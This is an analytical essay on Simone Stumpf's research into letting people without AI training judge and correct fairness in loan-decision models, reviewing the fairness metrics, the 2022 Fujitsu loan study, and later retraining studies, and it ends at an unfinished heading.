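# Simone Stumpf on involving end users in judging and fixing AI fairness

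## Why does Stumpf want people without AI training to judge a model's fairness?

Simone Stumpf is Professor of Responsible and Interactive AI at the University of Glasgow. She studies how people use machine learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from past cases and apply them to new ones. Her university staff page, *Professor Simone Stumpf*, lists publications from 2002 onwards on subjects including smart heating, dementia and object recognisers that blind people can teach. She says there that her main aim is to empower all users to use AI effectively. Part of her work concerns whether a model, such as one that decides on loan applications, treats people fairly, and who gets to judge that.

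Stumpf thinks AI experts should not judge a model's fairness alone, because fairness is a human value whose demands change with the setting. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2021; journal publication 2022), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues argue that experts struggle to choose the right formula for a given context, and that numbers alone leave out the values that shape what people perceive as fair. *Human-in-the-loop fairness*, a later paper on retraining models with users' feedback, starts from the same premises and adds that people's perspectives may conflict. Stumpf and five co-authors put the conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *The Need for User-centred Assessment of AI Fairness and Correctness*.

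Stumpf objects to the way fairness is usually assessed. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) describes how AI experts typically choose which personal characteristics to check, take a ready-made formula and apply an accepted threshold. Most software for assessing fairness is also designed for these experts. In the abstract for a 2022 talk, *Interpretability, Fairness, Controllability*, Stumpf wrote that researchers had made great strides in explaining models to people, but that work on involving stakeholders in fairness and control had lagged behind.

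In these studies, an end user is a person who uses the interface and isn't required to have training in AI or lending; some of the papers prefer "lay user". A decision subject is a person about whom an AI system decides, such as a loan applicant. Nakao and colleagues combine the two when they describe end users as people on the receiving end of loan decisions. But someone who inspects strangers' applications in an online study has no loan at stake, and the moral case for having a say is strongest for people who do.

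### What the formulas measure

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic on which the law restricts discrimination, such as gender or age. Group fairness means that a model treats people who share such an attribute the same as other groups. Subgroup fairness applies that standard to groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as young women. Individual fairness means that a model treats similar people similarly, whatever group they belong to. There are many fairness metrics, which are formulas for scoring how equally a model treats groups or individuals.

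To see how they differ, suppose a lender has 100 applicants in Group A and 100 in Group B, and somebody knows in advance who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Of these, accepted | 48 | 30 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, accepted | 12 | 15 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| True positive rate (accepted among those who would repay) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
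| False positive rate (accepted among those who would not) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Disparate impact is the acceptance rate of one group divided by that of the others. A value of 1 means parity, and practitioners often treat values under 0.8 as unfair. For Group B it is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the lender fails this test, though three more loans to Group B would bring the value to exactly 0.80. The demographic parity ratio divides the lowest group acceptance rate by the highest. With two groups it is also 0.75. With three or more, the two measures can differ, because disparate impact compares one group with all the others combined.

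The average odds difference takes repayment into account. It averages the gaps between groups in true positive rates and false positive rates, and 0 means parity. Here the gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the average is 0.10. The two gaps are more informative than their mean. This lender turns away 40% of the creditworthy people in Group B and 20% of those in Group A, but it approves the same share of people who would not repay in both groups.

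Suppose 80 people in Group A and 50 in Group B have jobs, and in both groups the model accepts 70% of applicants with jobs and 20% of those without. That gives 56 + 4 = 60 acceptances in Group A and 35 + 10 = 45 in Group B, the same totals as before. The disparate impact is still 0.75, but the lender now satisfies conditional statistical parity, which means that acceptance rates are equal between groups once people are matched on a relevant factor, such as employment.

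Splitting a group further can reveal a gap that its overall acceptance rate doesn't show. If Group B consists of 50 men and 50 women, and the model accepts 30 of the men and 15 of the women, the men's acceptance rate is 0.60, the same as Group A's, and the women's is half that (0.30).

Two more metrics need information beyond counts. Counterfactual fairness means that a decision would stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different. But other facts about the person might also have been different. For example, a woman's income may reflect career breaks that she would not have taken as a man, so an analyst has to decide whether to change the income too. Consistency measures how often similar people receive the same decision, so an analyst must first define "similar".

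So the same 200 decisions pass one reasonable check and fail another. Calculation cannot settle whether unemployment is a fair reason to refuse a loan to people from a group with less work, so somebody has to judge. This is the best argument for Stumpf's position, and it holds even if experts are careful and unbiased.

These formulas also leave out some ideas of fairness. Stumpf's November 2024 lecture slides, *Transparency and Explainable AI (XAI)*, include a page from a survey in which members of the public ranked six statements of fairness for an AI recruitment tool. Three of the six concerned equal treatment of people or groups. A lender could score perfectly on every metric above without meeting the other three: that people receive dignity and respect, that the process is logical and objective, and that somebody explains it.

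### Where the 0.8 threshold comes from

Nakao and colleagues write that under US law a disparate impact below 0.8 means discrimination on a protected attribute. The original "four-fifths rule" is weaker and concerns employment. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted with three other federal bodies. Under the rule, enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. An employer can then defend the procedure by validating it, for instance with data showing that it predicts job performance.

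The rule also has exceptions. A smaller gap may count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not if the numbers are small. If the invented lender had seen only 20 applicants from each group and accepted 12 from one and 9 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance could easily explain a difference of three people.

The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group in employment. They do not cover lending, they exclude duties under the age discrimination act, and they do not list citizenship, the attribute at issue in the 2022 loan study.

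The Uniform Guidelines have also lost much of their standing since that study. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute. The federal personnel office then removed references to them from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, a page by the law firm NT Lakis. By October, the EEOC had sent its proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency's agenda projected that it would take final action in November 2026 and that the change would take effect in January 2027, but it had not issued a final rule when the National Law Review described the plan.

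For loan models, 0.8 is a convention that researchers borrowed from hiring. They can still use it as a fixed reference point for comparing two versions of a model, but moving from 0.79 to 0.81 does not make a model lawful or fair.

### From debugging to fairness

To judge a model, end users need to see how it works and have some way to change it. Stumpf already had a design approach for this, called explanatory debugging, from earlier work on other kinds of software. The system explains its decisions to users and lets them correct it through those explanations. Todd Kulesza, Margaret Burnett, Weng-Keen Wong and Stumpf set out the principles of explanatory debugging in 2015.

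The explanations should follow four principles. They should be iterative, so users get them in small pieces, in place, as they explore. They should be sound, meaning truthful to the underlying model, and complete, meaning they show as much as possible of the information behind a prediction. They should also not overwhelm users. This last principle conflicts with completeness, since a full account of a model with dozens of inputs is more than most people will read, and Nakao and colleagues acknowledge that designers must trade one off against the other.

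The other four govern corrections. A correction should be actionable, meaning that the user makes it directly on the explanation, and it should be reversible. The system should honour the correction by building it into the model, and show its effect through incremental changes, so that users can tell whether they are getting closer to what they wanted. In a loan model, the natural thing to correct is a feature weight, a number that sets how strongly the model counts one piece of information, such as income, in its decision. The 2022 loan prototype let users change these weights but did not apply the changes while they watched, so it met only some of the four.

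In the 2015 experiment, as Stumpf's slides summarise it, 77 participants used a program that sorted online newsgroup messages into hockey and baseball. One version, EluciDebug, explained its sorting and let people adjust the features it relied on. The other gave no explanations, and people could correct it only by labelling messages. EluciDebug finished with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other version. Its users had adjusted 47 messages, while the others had to label 182. They also scored higher on understanding the system, 15.8 against 10.4, and reported no greater workload.

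That is a good result for the package, but it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, because the two versions also differed in the controls they offered. The more important limit for fairness is that sorting hockey and baseball messages has correct answers, and anyone can check whether a message came from the hockey group.

In the earlier work, a "bug" was a misprediction that failed to meet the user's expectations. Nakao and colleagues extend the word to "fairness bugs", biases that do not conform to the user's expectations of fairness. This removes the correct answer against which a misprediction could be checked, because a refused loan is a fairness bug only relative to somebody's expectations, and two users can hold opposite expectations about the same application. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem as a limitation, noting that a user who fixes decisions that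 look wrong might not systematically expose or remove bias in the model or its data. A user can therefore find and correct a problem, as the method intends, without making the model fairer by any measure that another person would accept.

### The partnership with Fujitsu

Stumpf did most of this work with researchers at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company. She wrote the 2022 loan paper with Yuri Nakao of Fujitsu, who is first author, Aisha Naseer of Fujitsu's European research arm, and Subeida Ahmed and Lorenzo Strappelli of City, University of London. A related workshop paper on design methods (Stumpf, Nakao and colleagues, 2021) also had two co-authors from the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Lin Luo, at Glasgow, leads the later studies of stakeholders and their disagreements, working with Mathieu Chollet of Glasgow and with Nakao and Hiroya Inakoshi of Fujitsu. *EARN Fairness* (Luo,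 Nakao and colleagues, 2024) argues for stakeholder input on metrics, and *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) examines how stakeholders reach their decisions.

Nakao and colleagues got the loan records for their 2022 study from an unnamed "project partner" in financial services. Their manuscript does not acknowledge a funder. But Fujitsu has some reason to hope that the method works, since its staff are among the authors and Stumpf's slides list the company's AI ethics assessment guide among industry guidelines. To their credit, Nakao and colleagues do report that some users' changes made the model less fair.

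### The objections, and how far the reply goes

Nakao and colleagues raise three objections to their own project: end users may lack the technical skill; fairness may be a human right, which ought to apply universally and consistently; and end users have their own biases, which an AI system could reproduce. They answer all three by saying that present practice has removed end users from any control over AI that affects them and left design to "a cadre of ML experts and data scientists". They add that end users should not be the "sole arbiters" of fairness, but might provide important input to others.

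This is a reason to give end users a voice, but it isn't evidence that they can use it well. A person may recognise an unfair refusal without knowing which weight to change. In the invented example, a user who saw the gap between the groups might tell the model to ignore group membership, but the gap would remain because it arises entirely through employment.

Stumpf's later work includes a project she leads on participatory audits, in which people without AI expertise look for the harms an AI system could cause. In University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), she says the aim is to help them use their "lived experience" to identify and report those harms. According to the announcement, such people offer unexpected insights but need significant support to give the most useful feedback. The objection about skill therefore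 becomes a practical question of how much support is enough and who pays for it.

Stumpf and her co-authors give less of an answer to the argument that fairness is universal. If fairness is a right, an applicant's protection should not depend on which users a bank happened to consult. The researchers could fairly reply that experts do not apply one standard either, since they pick metrics case by case. The law could also set a minimum, because end users would not be the sole judges. But Nakao and colleagues do not say what that minimum should be, and the objection is harder to dismiss because they are themselves interested in how fairness judgements vary between cultures.

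The researchers' reply is weakest on bias, and they supply much of the evidence against it themselves. They cite findings that people rate an algorithm as fairer when it decides in their favour, even if it is biased against some groups, and that a defendant's race affected people's judgements of whether the defendant would reoffend. They propose a future mechanism to tell good feedback from bad, but it would need a standard of good feedback. The obvious candidate is a fairness metric, which they had hoped to do without. Two Fujitsu researchers, Yokota and Nakao, still treat the matter as open in *Stakeholder Participation in AI Auditing*, which lists bias from uneven or manipulated user feedback among the challenges of having stakeholders audit AI. Manipulation is a real worry with loans, because applicants have an interest in the result.

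The proposed role for people without AI training has grown since 2022, when end users were meant to give input to other stakeholders. By 2025, Luo and colleagues wanted stakeholders to choose attributes, metrics and thresholds on an equal footing with AI experts. This larger role makes it more important that end users' corrections make a model fairer.

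## Could end users find and reduce unfairness in a loan model?

Nakao and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study. They designed an interface with the help of 12 people, then gave it to 388 others along with a loan model that favoured citizens over foreigners, and measured how the users' corrections affected that bias.

### Designing the interface

The 12 participants had no special knowledge of AI or lending, but all had applied for a loan. Three were in the USA, five in the UK and four in Japan. Each national group met online for two two-hour workshops, three weeks apart.

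In the first workshop, participants discussed four invented loan applications. Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score, wanted a small loan for a used car and got it. Jennifer Clary's details were very similar, but the AI turned her down. It also turned down Sadia Mohammed, who had a part-time job, a low income and a low credit score. Kwame Odejima looked like a risky borrower too, yet he got his loan. (In Japan, Benson became Kazufumi Takahashi and Odejima became Dũng Nguyên.) The researchers wrote the Clary case to look plainly unfair, and the Mohammed case partly to see whether anyone would suspect bias over age or minority status.

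The researchers turned what they heard into a clickable mock-up, which the participants criticised in the second workshop. Most of the requests became panels or controls in the finished prototype.

| What participants wanted to know or do | What the researchers built |
|---|---|
| How many applications the model accepts | An overview of acceptances and rejections, with a running count of the user's own "fair" and "unfair" marks |
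| What information the model uses, and how much each item counts | A plain explanation of the model, with every attribute, its weight, and the share of applications accepted across its range of values |
| How sure the model is | A list of applications with an acceptance probability for each, which users can sort and filter |
| What helped or hurt a particular applicant | A bar chart of weights for each application, in blue for a positive effect and red for a negative one |
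| Change how much an item counts | A "suggest changes" mode in which users drag the bars |
| Compare similar applicants who got different answers | A scatterplot of applications by similarity and acceptance probability, with a side-by-side view |

Some of these requests came from distrust. Participants feared that the model used attributes they hadn't been told about, and one in the UK objected to the reasoning that "you've got a certain postcode so you must be from a certain community". Another did not know what a credit score of 921 meant, so the researchers added notes on where each figure came from. Others felt that some cases were too unclear for a machine to decide, and the prototype lets users flag an application for a person to review.

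This process was "co-design" only in a loose sense, because the participants supplied wishes and criticism while the researchers drew the screens. In *Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency*, Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues (2021) explain that the pandemic forced the workshops online and that they would have preferred three longer ones. They also concede that an interface fitted to the way users already think may build in the users' biases.

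### The model and its bias

Stumpf and colleagues name the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo as the source of the model's data, which cover 1,000 real loan applications and the decision on each. Nakao and colleagues kept 26 attributes, including income, loan purpose, years with the bank and nationality. They trained the model on 700 applications and held back 300 for testing.

Its balanced accuracy on those 300 was 0.618. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted applications that the model also accepts and the share of rejected ones that it also rejects. Guessing would score 0.5, so users were inspecting a model that was rather poor at predicting the bank's decisions. Because the model was learning to predict those decisions, even a perfect score would have meant only that it agreed with the bank.

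The bias concerned nationality, which the data recorded as "citizen" or "foreign". Disparate impact, the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates, was 0.854 in the bank's original data and 0.718 in the model's decisions. The bias arose in training rather than by the researchers' design, and training roughly doubled the distance from parity.

### How dragging a weight changes a decision

The model is a logistic regression, which adds up a contribution from each attribute to get a score, s, and converts the score into a probability of acceptance:

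p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of zero gives 50%, and the model accepts anyone above that.

In an invented example, a foreign applicant's income contributes +0.9 to the score, years with the bank +0.2, credit risk −0.6 and nationality −0.8. The total is −0.3, which gives a probability of 43%, so the model rejects the application. If a user drags the nationality bar to zero, the score rises to +0.5 and the probability to 62%, and the applicant gets the loan. Halving the nationality penalty would also be enough, since a score of +0.1 gives 52%.

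The user could instead leave nationality alone and drag credit risk to zero. The score would then be +0.3 and the probability 57%. This applicant gets the loan either way, but in the second case the model still penalises people for being foreign.

### What 388 users did with it

Nakao and colleagues recruited their users through Prolific, an online research platform, and paid them £3.50 for about half an hour. They dropped another 155 people who had rushed, failed to use the interface or left questionnaires unfinished. The abstract describes the intended users as "ordinary end-users without any technical or domain background", but more than half of the 388 who remained had programming experience or some familiarity with AI, machine learning or statistics. That makes it harder to generalise from them to the average loan applicant.

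After a five-minute tutorial, users had 20 minutes with the 300 test applications. The researchers set no specific tasks but asked them to consider whether the system made fair decisions and to suggest improvements. On average, each user marked 27.8 applications as fair and 6.8 as unfair, or one every 35 seconds. They rated the work as fairly demanding mentally, but over three quarters said there was nothing else they wanted to see or do in the interface.

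When asked how they had judged fairness, 26% of users mentioned affordability (whether the applicant could manage the loan), 16% equality of opportunity and 15% individual fairness. The most common criterion therefore did not involve comparing groups, and a user who applies it may well object to a loan that the model approved. Many users did object to approvals. Of the 2,637 "unfair" marks, 57.6% were for accepted citizens, 20.1% for rejected citizens, 14.4% for rejected foreigners and 7.9% for accepted foreigners.

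The researchers conclude that participants seemed able to identify the nationality problem. Those percentages are weak support for this, because accepted citizens may have been the most common kind of application. Better evidence is that, on average, 0.243 of the marks on a foreigner's application were "unfair", compared with 0.159 on a citizen's, a statistically significant difference. But about a third of the "unfair" marks on foreigners' applications were objections to an acceptance, and acting on those would have widened the gap. Many users also said afterwards that they had found no systematic errors, so they may have reacted to individual cases without noticing a pattern.

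### Did their changes make the model fairer?

Of the 388 users, 230 changed at least one weight. They edited 3.7 applications each on average, but the standard deviation was 7.6, so a minority must have made a large share of the edits.

Nakao and colleagues measured the effect of these edits in two ways. First, they averaged the weights users had suggested for each application and recalculated the decision, keeping the original weights where nobody had suggested a change. Disparate impact rose from 0.718 to 0.814. Then they made a separate model for each user by averaging that person's suggested weights across the applications they had edited. Of the 230 users, 115 raised disparate impact, to 0.91 on average, and 115 lowered it, to 0.63 on average.

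The pooled figure looks better than the other one but is less useful. The researchers calculated it on the same applications that users had edited, and each edited application ended up with its own set of weights, so a bank could not apply the result to new applicants. The pooled figure is also below the 0.854 in the bank's own data, so the users' combined edits did not fully undo the bias that training had added.

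The single-user results are a better test, since one user's weights could in principle be applied to new applicants. A bank that picked one of these users at random would have had an even chance of making the disparity worse. But the gains were larger than the losses, and the average across all 230 was 0.77, which is better than the original model. Some of the improved values must have passed 1, meaning that those models favoured foreigners over citizens, and the researchers counted these among the increases. If every improved value had lain between 0.718 and 1, with a mean of 0.91, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.13, but it was 0.15.

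People dragging bars at random might also produce a roughly even split, and Nakao and colleagues did not compare their results with random changes. They could easily have done so by simulating 230 users who made as many edits, of the same size, as the participants did, but on arbitrary attributes, and counting how many raised disparate impact.

The pooled result needs that comparison just as much, because noise can make a model look fairer. A lender who tossed a coin for every application would accept both groups at about the same rate and score close to 1. Accuracy after the changes would help show whether something like this had happened, but the researchers do not report it.

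They also don't report the new acceptance rates. Suppose a model accepts 60% of citizens and 43% of foreigners, which gives a disparate impact of 0.72. If it then accepts only 53% of citizens, the ratio rises to 0.81 even though no more foreigners get loans. Since most of the "unfair" marks were on accepted citizens, this could be part of what happened.

The half of users who improved the model did not weight nationality significantly differently from the half who made it worse (p = 0.27). This surprised the researchers, and it is the most awkward result for the claim that users fixed the problem, because the two groups should have differed if users had spotted the bias and corrected it. The clearest difference was in credit risk, where the weight averaged −0.81 among users who raised disparate impact and −1.0, with almost no variation, among those who lowered it. The weights for loan type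 and joint mortgages also differed. The researchers list years with the bank as a fourth difference, though it missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07).

So the helpful users, like the second drag in the invented example, may have softened a penalty that happened to fall more heavily on foreigners. A foreign applicant who gets a loan has no reason to care why, but a bank that wants to use the method again should, because next time users might soften a penalty that falls mostly on citizens. The study shows that users' edits can change disparate impact a lot in either direction, but not that users can deliberately control the change.

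### Did culture matter?

Nakao and colleagues also looked for cultural differences using Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores each country on six dimensions. Hofstede began this work in the 1970s with surveys of IBM employees around the world. Three dimensions stood out in this study: masculinity (how assertive and competitive a society is), uncertainty avoidance (how uncomfortable it is with ambiguity), and indulgence (how freely it lets people enjoy themselves). The researchers assigned each user the scores of their country, usually the one they lived in, and split the users into high and low groups on each dimension.

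Users from countries with high uncertainty avoidance marked an average of 7.4 applications as unfair, compared with 4.5 for those from low-avoidance countries. Users from low-indulgence countries marked 7.4 as unfair, compared with 5.5 for those from high-indulgence countries. Users from high-masculinity countries marked 26.3 applications as fair, compared with 31.1 for those from low-masculinity countries.

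The researchers also pooled the weight changes separately for each group, and every group's changes raised disparate impact. The high uncertainty avoidance and low indulgence groups did best, both at 0.888. Three groups finished between 0.792 and 0.799, which the researchers describe as not fair enough, but these scores are less than 0.01 below a conventional threshold, too small a gap to support a conclusion about culture.

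The sample is a poor fit for the question. Of the 388 users, 345 came from Europe and two from Asia, so the analysis mostly compares some European countries with others. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the scores varied a lot within the sample. That variation helps less than it seems to, because everyone from the same country has the same six scores. If one country supplied many users who were strict for an unrelated reason, such as a recent lending scandal, their strictness would look like an effect of uncertainty avoidance. Two groups may have the same value of 0.888 because they contained largely the same people.

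The main comparison alone involved 18 tests (three measures on six dimensions). Five gave p-values below 0.05, when about one would be expected by chance. After a strict correction for 18 tests, only the differences in "unfair" marks for uncertainty avoidance and for indulgence remain significant, and no result for masculinity does.

Country scores are also a poor measure of a person's values. As the researchers note, Hofstede himself warned against applying them to individuals. *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models* extends the warning to sub-groups within countries, and people who take paid online studies are such a sub-group. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people* reports scores for 44,000 individuals in 54 countries on two dimensions of a revised model, and the scores of people from different countries overlapped widely.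 The Culture Factor, which publishes the country scores, grants in its *Frequently asked questions* that not everyone reflects their country's culture. It still considers the scores meaningful because everyone in a country grew up within its culture.

Two of the three dimensions may not measure anything stable. In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and Kaasa (2020) used survey data from over 50,000 people in 47 countries and could not replicate uncertainty avoidance or masculinity. They call both "misleading artifacts" of the IBM data.

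People in different countries may well judge loans differently. Nakao and colleagues suggest that Portuguese users might find more unfairness than Swedish ones, but say they lack the data to confirm it. Recruiting a few hundred people in each country would test this more directly than relying on Hofstede's national culture scores.

### What users could not see

Users never saw the effects of their changes, which is the most important limitation that Nakao and colleagues acknowledge. Explanatory debugging depends on that feedback, but the researchers calculated the effects only after the sessions. A user who lowered the weight on credit risk could not find out whether the gap between citizens and foreigners had narrowed or widened, or even whether the application they were looking at would now succeed.

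This is a good explanation for the even split, because few people could adjust a 26-attribute model well without seeing the effects of their edits. We also can't tell from the study whether users lacked the ability to fix the bias or just the information. The researchers suggest that showing users how their edits affect fairness metrics might make the feedback more effective.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. They scored the results only on disparate impact, which may not be the right metric and ignores the users' own criteria, such as affordability. They tried only one kind of correction, and suggest that users might instead change the decisions directly or edit a diagram of how the attributes influence one another. Users also had no fixed sum to lend, and the researchers expect that people might judge differently who deserves a loan if they did.

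Outsiders can't check the results because the bank's data are private, as Stumpf and her co-authors say in *Human-in-the-loop fairness*. In the same paper, they describe the attribute at issue in 2022 as non-protected.

The mixed feedback shaped a year-long project with Fujitsu called "End-users fixing fairness issues", or Effi, which the University of Glasgow's *Research project lends helping human hand to AI decisionmakers* announced in July 2022. The team planned to develop a new interface and new ways to build feedback into a model, and to identify problematic feedback and keep it out of the system. If feedback is judged by disparate impact, half of the people who changed weights in 2022 gave problematic feedback, though some of them may have made exactly the changes they thought were fair.

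## What happened when models were retrained on users' feedback?

Two later studies retrained a model on users' corrections. *Exploring the Impact of Lay User Feedback for Improving AI Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reported the first, in which 58 people gave feedback without seeing its effects. Stumpf is the last author, alongside Evdoxia Taka and Lin Luo of Glasgow and three Fujitsu researchers. A longer version from 2024, *Human-in-the-loop fairness*, added the second study, in which 66 people watched fairness metrics change as they worked.

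### New data and a new kind of model

The researchers replaced the Italian bank's private records with a public dataset from the lender Home Credit. They kept 49 attributes, including the protected attributes of gender, marital status and age. The data show which clients had trouble paying, and the model accepts applicants it predicts will pay without difficulty. Its accuracy score is therefore more informative than in 2022, when the model was trained only to reproduce a bank's decisions.

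The model is an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to an applicant and outputs a number. One tree might add 0.4 if the applicant has spent more than two years in the same job and subtract 0.3 otherwise, while the next uses income and housing. Each new tree is trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and the total is converted to a probability, as in 2022. The trees can give a low income less weight for a homeowner, but the model has no single weight for income that a user could drag to zero.

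### From a complaint to a retrained model

Suppose the model rejects a 24-year-old woman who rents her home, and a user marks the decision as unfair. The researchers change the label from "reject" to "accept", add her record to the training data and train the model again from scratch. If a user marks an acceptance as unfair, they add that record as a rejection.

When a user flips a rejected applicant's label, the retrained model will tend to accept more people like her, but the new label doesn't show which of her traits matter. The user may have objected to how the model treats young people, and the model may instead learn to accept more renters.

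Flipping also turns a moral objection into a claim about repayment, because "accept" in the training data stands for a client who paid without difficulty. In study 1 nobody knew whether the applicants would have paid, since the 1,000 applications had no recorded outcomes. The applications in study 2 did have outcomes, but the researchers write only that they flipped the "target value", which could mean the recorded outcome or the model's prediction. If they flipped the recorded outcome, then when a user complained that the model had rejected a good borrower, that borrower's label would have changed from "accept" to "reject". This matters because the model was wrong about roughly three applications in ten. The code is public, so somebody could check which value was flipped.

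Taka and colleagues tried three retraining methods in study 1. The first used both "fair" and "unfair" marks, with decisions marked "fair" included unchanged. The second used only the "unfair" marks. The third used both kinds of mark and the weights users suggested.

They applied each method in two ways. They retrained a global model on all participants' feedback at once, and they retrained a personal model after each item of feedback from a single participant.

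The personal scores in study 1 varied so much between items that the researchers reported a running average, which can differ from the final model's score. For example, if someone's demographic parity ratio went 0.76, 0.76, 0.78, 0.78, 0.80, 0.80 over six corrections, the reported figure would be 0.78, but the final model, which is the one a lender would use, would score 0.80.

### What the weight sliders did

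In 2022, dragging a bar to zero removed that attribute's contribution to the score. In the new studies, the researchers passed users' weights to XGBoost through its feature_weights argument, which does something quite different.

XGBoost can hide a random selection of attributes from each tree, or from each question within a tree, to make the trees more varied. According to XGBoost's *Python API Reference*, feature_weights sets the probability that each attribute is selected when this sampling is on. A commenter in the forum thread *Feature_weights does not work as expected* points out that decision trees have no real "coefficient" to set. feature_weights doesn't control how much an attribute counts once a tree uses it, or whether it helps or hurts the applicant.

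An XGBoost demonstration uses a sampling setting of 0.2. With 49 attributes, about ten would then be available for each question in the tree. If a user lowered the weight on gender, it would appear among those ten less often, but whenever it appeared, the tree could use it as freely as before.

Sampling is also off by default. XGBoost's parameter guide lists all the sampling settings as 1 unless changed, so every tree can use every attribute. With those settings, users' weights would have had no effect. Taka and colleagues do not report which setting they used.

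The sliders did not work as users had reason to expect. The interface presented each slider as the weight the model gives an attribute in its decisions, and explanatory debugging requires a system to honour users' corrections. The results "with weights" are therefore poor evidence on whether people without AI training can choose good weights.

### Study 1: feedback without seeing the effects

The 58 participants had no background in AI and spent 20 minutes with the interface. Before their feedback, the demographic parity ratio was 0.76 for gender, 0.65 for marital status and 0.46 for age.

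In the global models, this ratio improved for every attribute under every method, by 2.02% on average. The equal opportunity difference, the gap between groups in true positive rates alone, improved by 7.01% on average. The average odds difference improved by a mean of 4.4% across the nine changes in the researchers' table. They report an average improvement of 10.67%, but that can't be right for the results as a whole, because only one of the nine changes is that large.

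These changes are small. Gender went from 0.76 to 0.77, age from 0.46 to 0.47, and marital status reached 0.68 at best. After retraining, the age group with the lowest acceptance rate still got loans at less than half the rate of the group with the highest.

Accuracy fell under all three methods. The largest fall, from 66.59% to 64.95%, came from using the "unfair" marks alone and meant about 16 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. The researchers also considered this method the best for group fairness, and they note that reducing bias often means losing some accuracy. A lender might find this loss acceptable, but would want to know whether the extra mistakes were refusals of people who would have repaid or loans to people who could not, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

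The 2023 and 2024 versions analyse feedback from the same 58 people but get different results. With both kinds of mark, the ratio for marital status fell by 3.57% in the first version and rose by 1.77% in the second. With weights added, the ratio for age fell by 5.77% in the first and rose by 1.03% in the second. Since reanalysis changed these results by more than five percentage points, an average gain of 2% is weak evidence of improvement. In both versions, however, pooling only the "unfair" marks improved the demographic parity ratio and the average odds difference for all three attributes.

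The personal models did less well. When they were retrained on "unfair" marks alone, the average ratio rose by 0.27% for gender but fell by 0.36% for marital status and 1.69% for age. The researchers describe slight improvements on age, but all three metrics reported for it in their table got worse. About a quarter of participants lowered the ratio for gender, a better result than the even split of 2022, and most of that quarter also lowered it for the other attributes. Participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not predict the effect of their feedback, though 58 people are too few to rule out a modest link.

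In the 2023 version, Taka and colleagues suggest that the improvements may have been "happy accidents" that occurred while participants tried to fix other things. I think that is the most plausible reading, since fewer than half of the participants adjusted any one protected attribute. The researchers also described participants as "flying blind", which was the reason for the second study.

### Study 2: feedback with the metrics on screen

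The new interface showed accuracy, the demographic parity ratio and the average odds difference, with bar charts of acceptances for each group. Participants could mark decisions only as unfair. The model retrained after every item of feedback, and participants could then see the new decisions and metrics and undo their last change. To reduce the mental load, the researchers dropped the diagram of how attributes influence one another, which only about a quarter of participants in study 1 had clicked on.

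This was closer to explanatory debugging than anything in the earlier loan studies. If missing information had been the main obstacle in 2022, the displayed metrics should now have improved.

| | Before feedback | Global model, labels only | Global model, labels and weights | Personal models, labels only (mean) | Personal models, labels and weights (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demographic parity ratio (1 is parity)** | | | | | |
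| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| **Average odds difference (0 is parity)** | | | | | |
| Gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Retraining mostly did not make the models fairer. The global model retrained on labels alone used the method that had looked best in study 1, but this time only marital status improved on both fairness metrics. Adding weights made the results worse, with age falling to 0.53. Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.2% with labels alone and to 68.0% with weights added.

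The difference between the two global models hints that XGBoost's sampling was on, because without sampling, identical training data should have produced identical models. But the training data may not have been identical. If sampling was on, some of the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers say the changes for gender are so slight that the results "can still be considered fair", and that the ratio stays above 0.8. That is true with labels only, but with weights the ratio is 0.78. They also report an average improvement of 2.77% for marital status. I can reproduce that number only by averaging the five results that improved and leaving out the one that got worse. The average of all six is 1.8%.

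In the personal models, the average odds difference for age improved from 0.34 to 0.32, but the demographic parity ratio for age got worse. Most participants improved the average odds difference by a lot, but some made it much worse.

The gap between two groups' acceptance rates can narrow while the ratio between them also falls, if a model becomes stricter with everyone. Suppose the least favoured age group has an acceptance rate of 34% and the most favoured has 50%, a ratio of 0.68 and a gap of 16 points. If the rates drop to 25% and 39%, the gap narrows to 14 points but the ratio falls to 0.64. The results tables do not give the acceptance rates needed to tell whether this happened.

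The 2023 version suggested that the "wisdom of the crowd" could help, because pooled feedback had improved fairness on marital status and age where most individuals' feedback had made it worse. In study 2, pooling had the opposite effect on the average odds difference for age. The labels-only method is also an odd way to consult a crowd, because if nine people think a decision is fair and one thinks it is unfair, only the one complaint enters the training data.

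### Does feedback improve fairness metrics?

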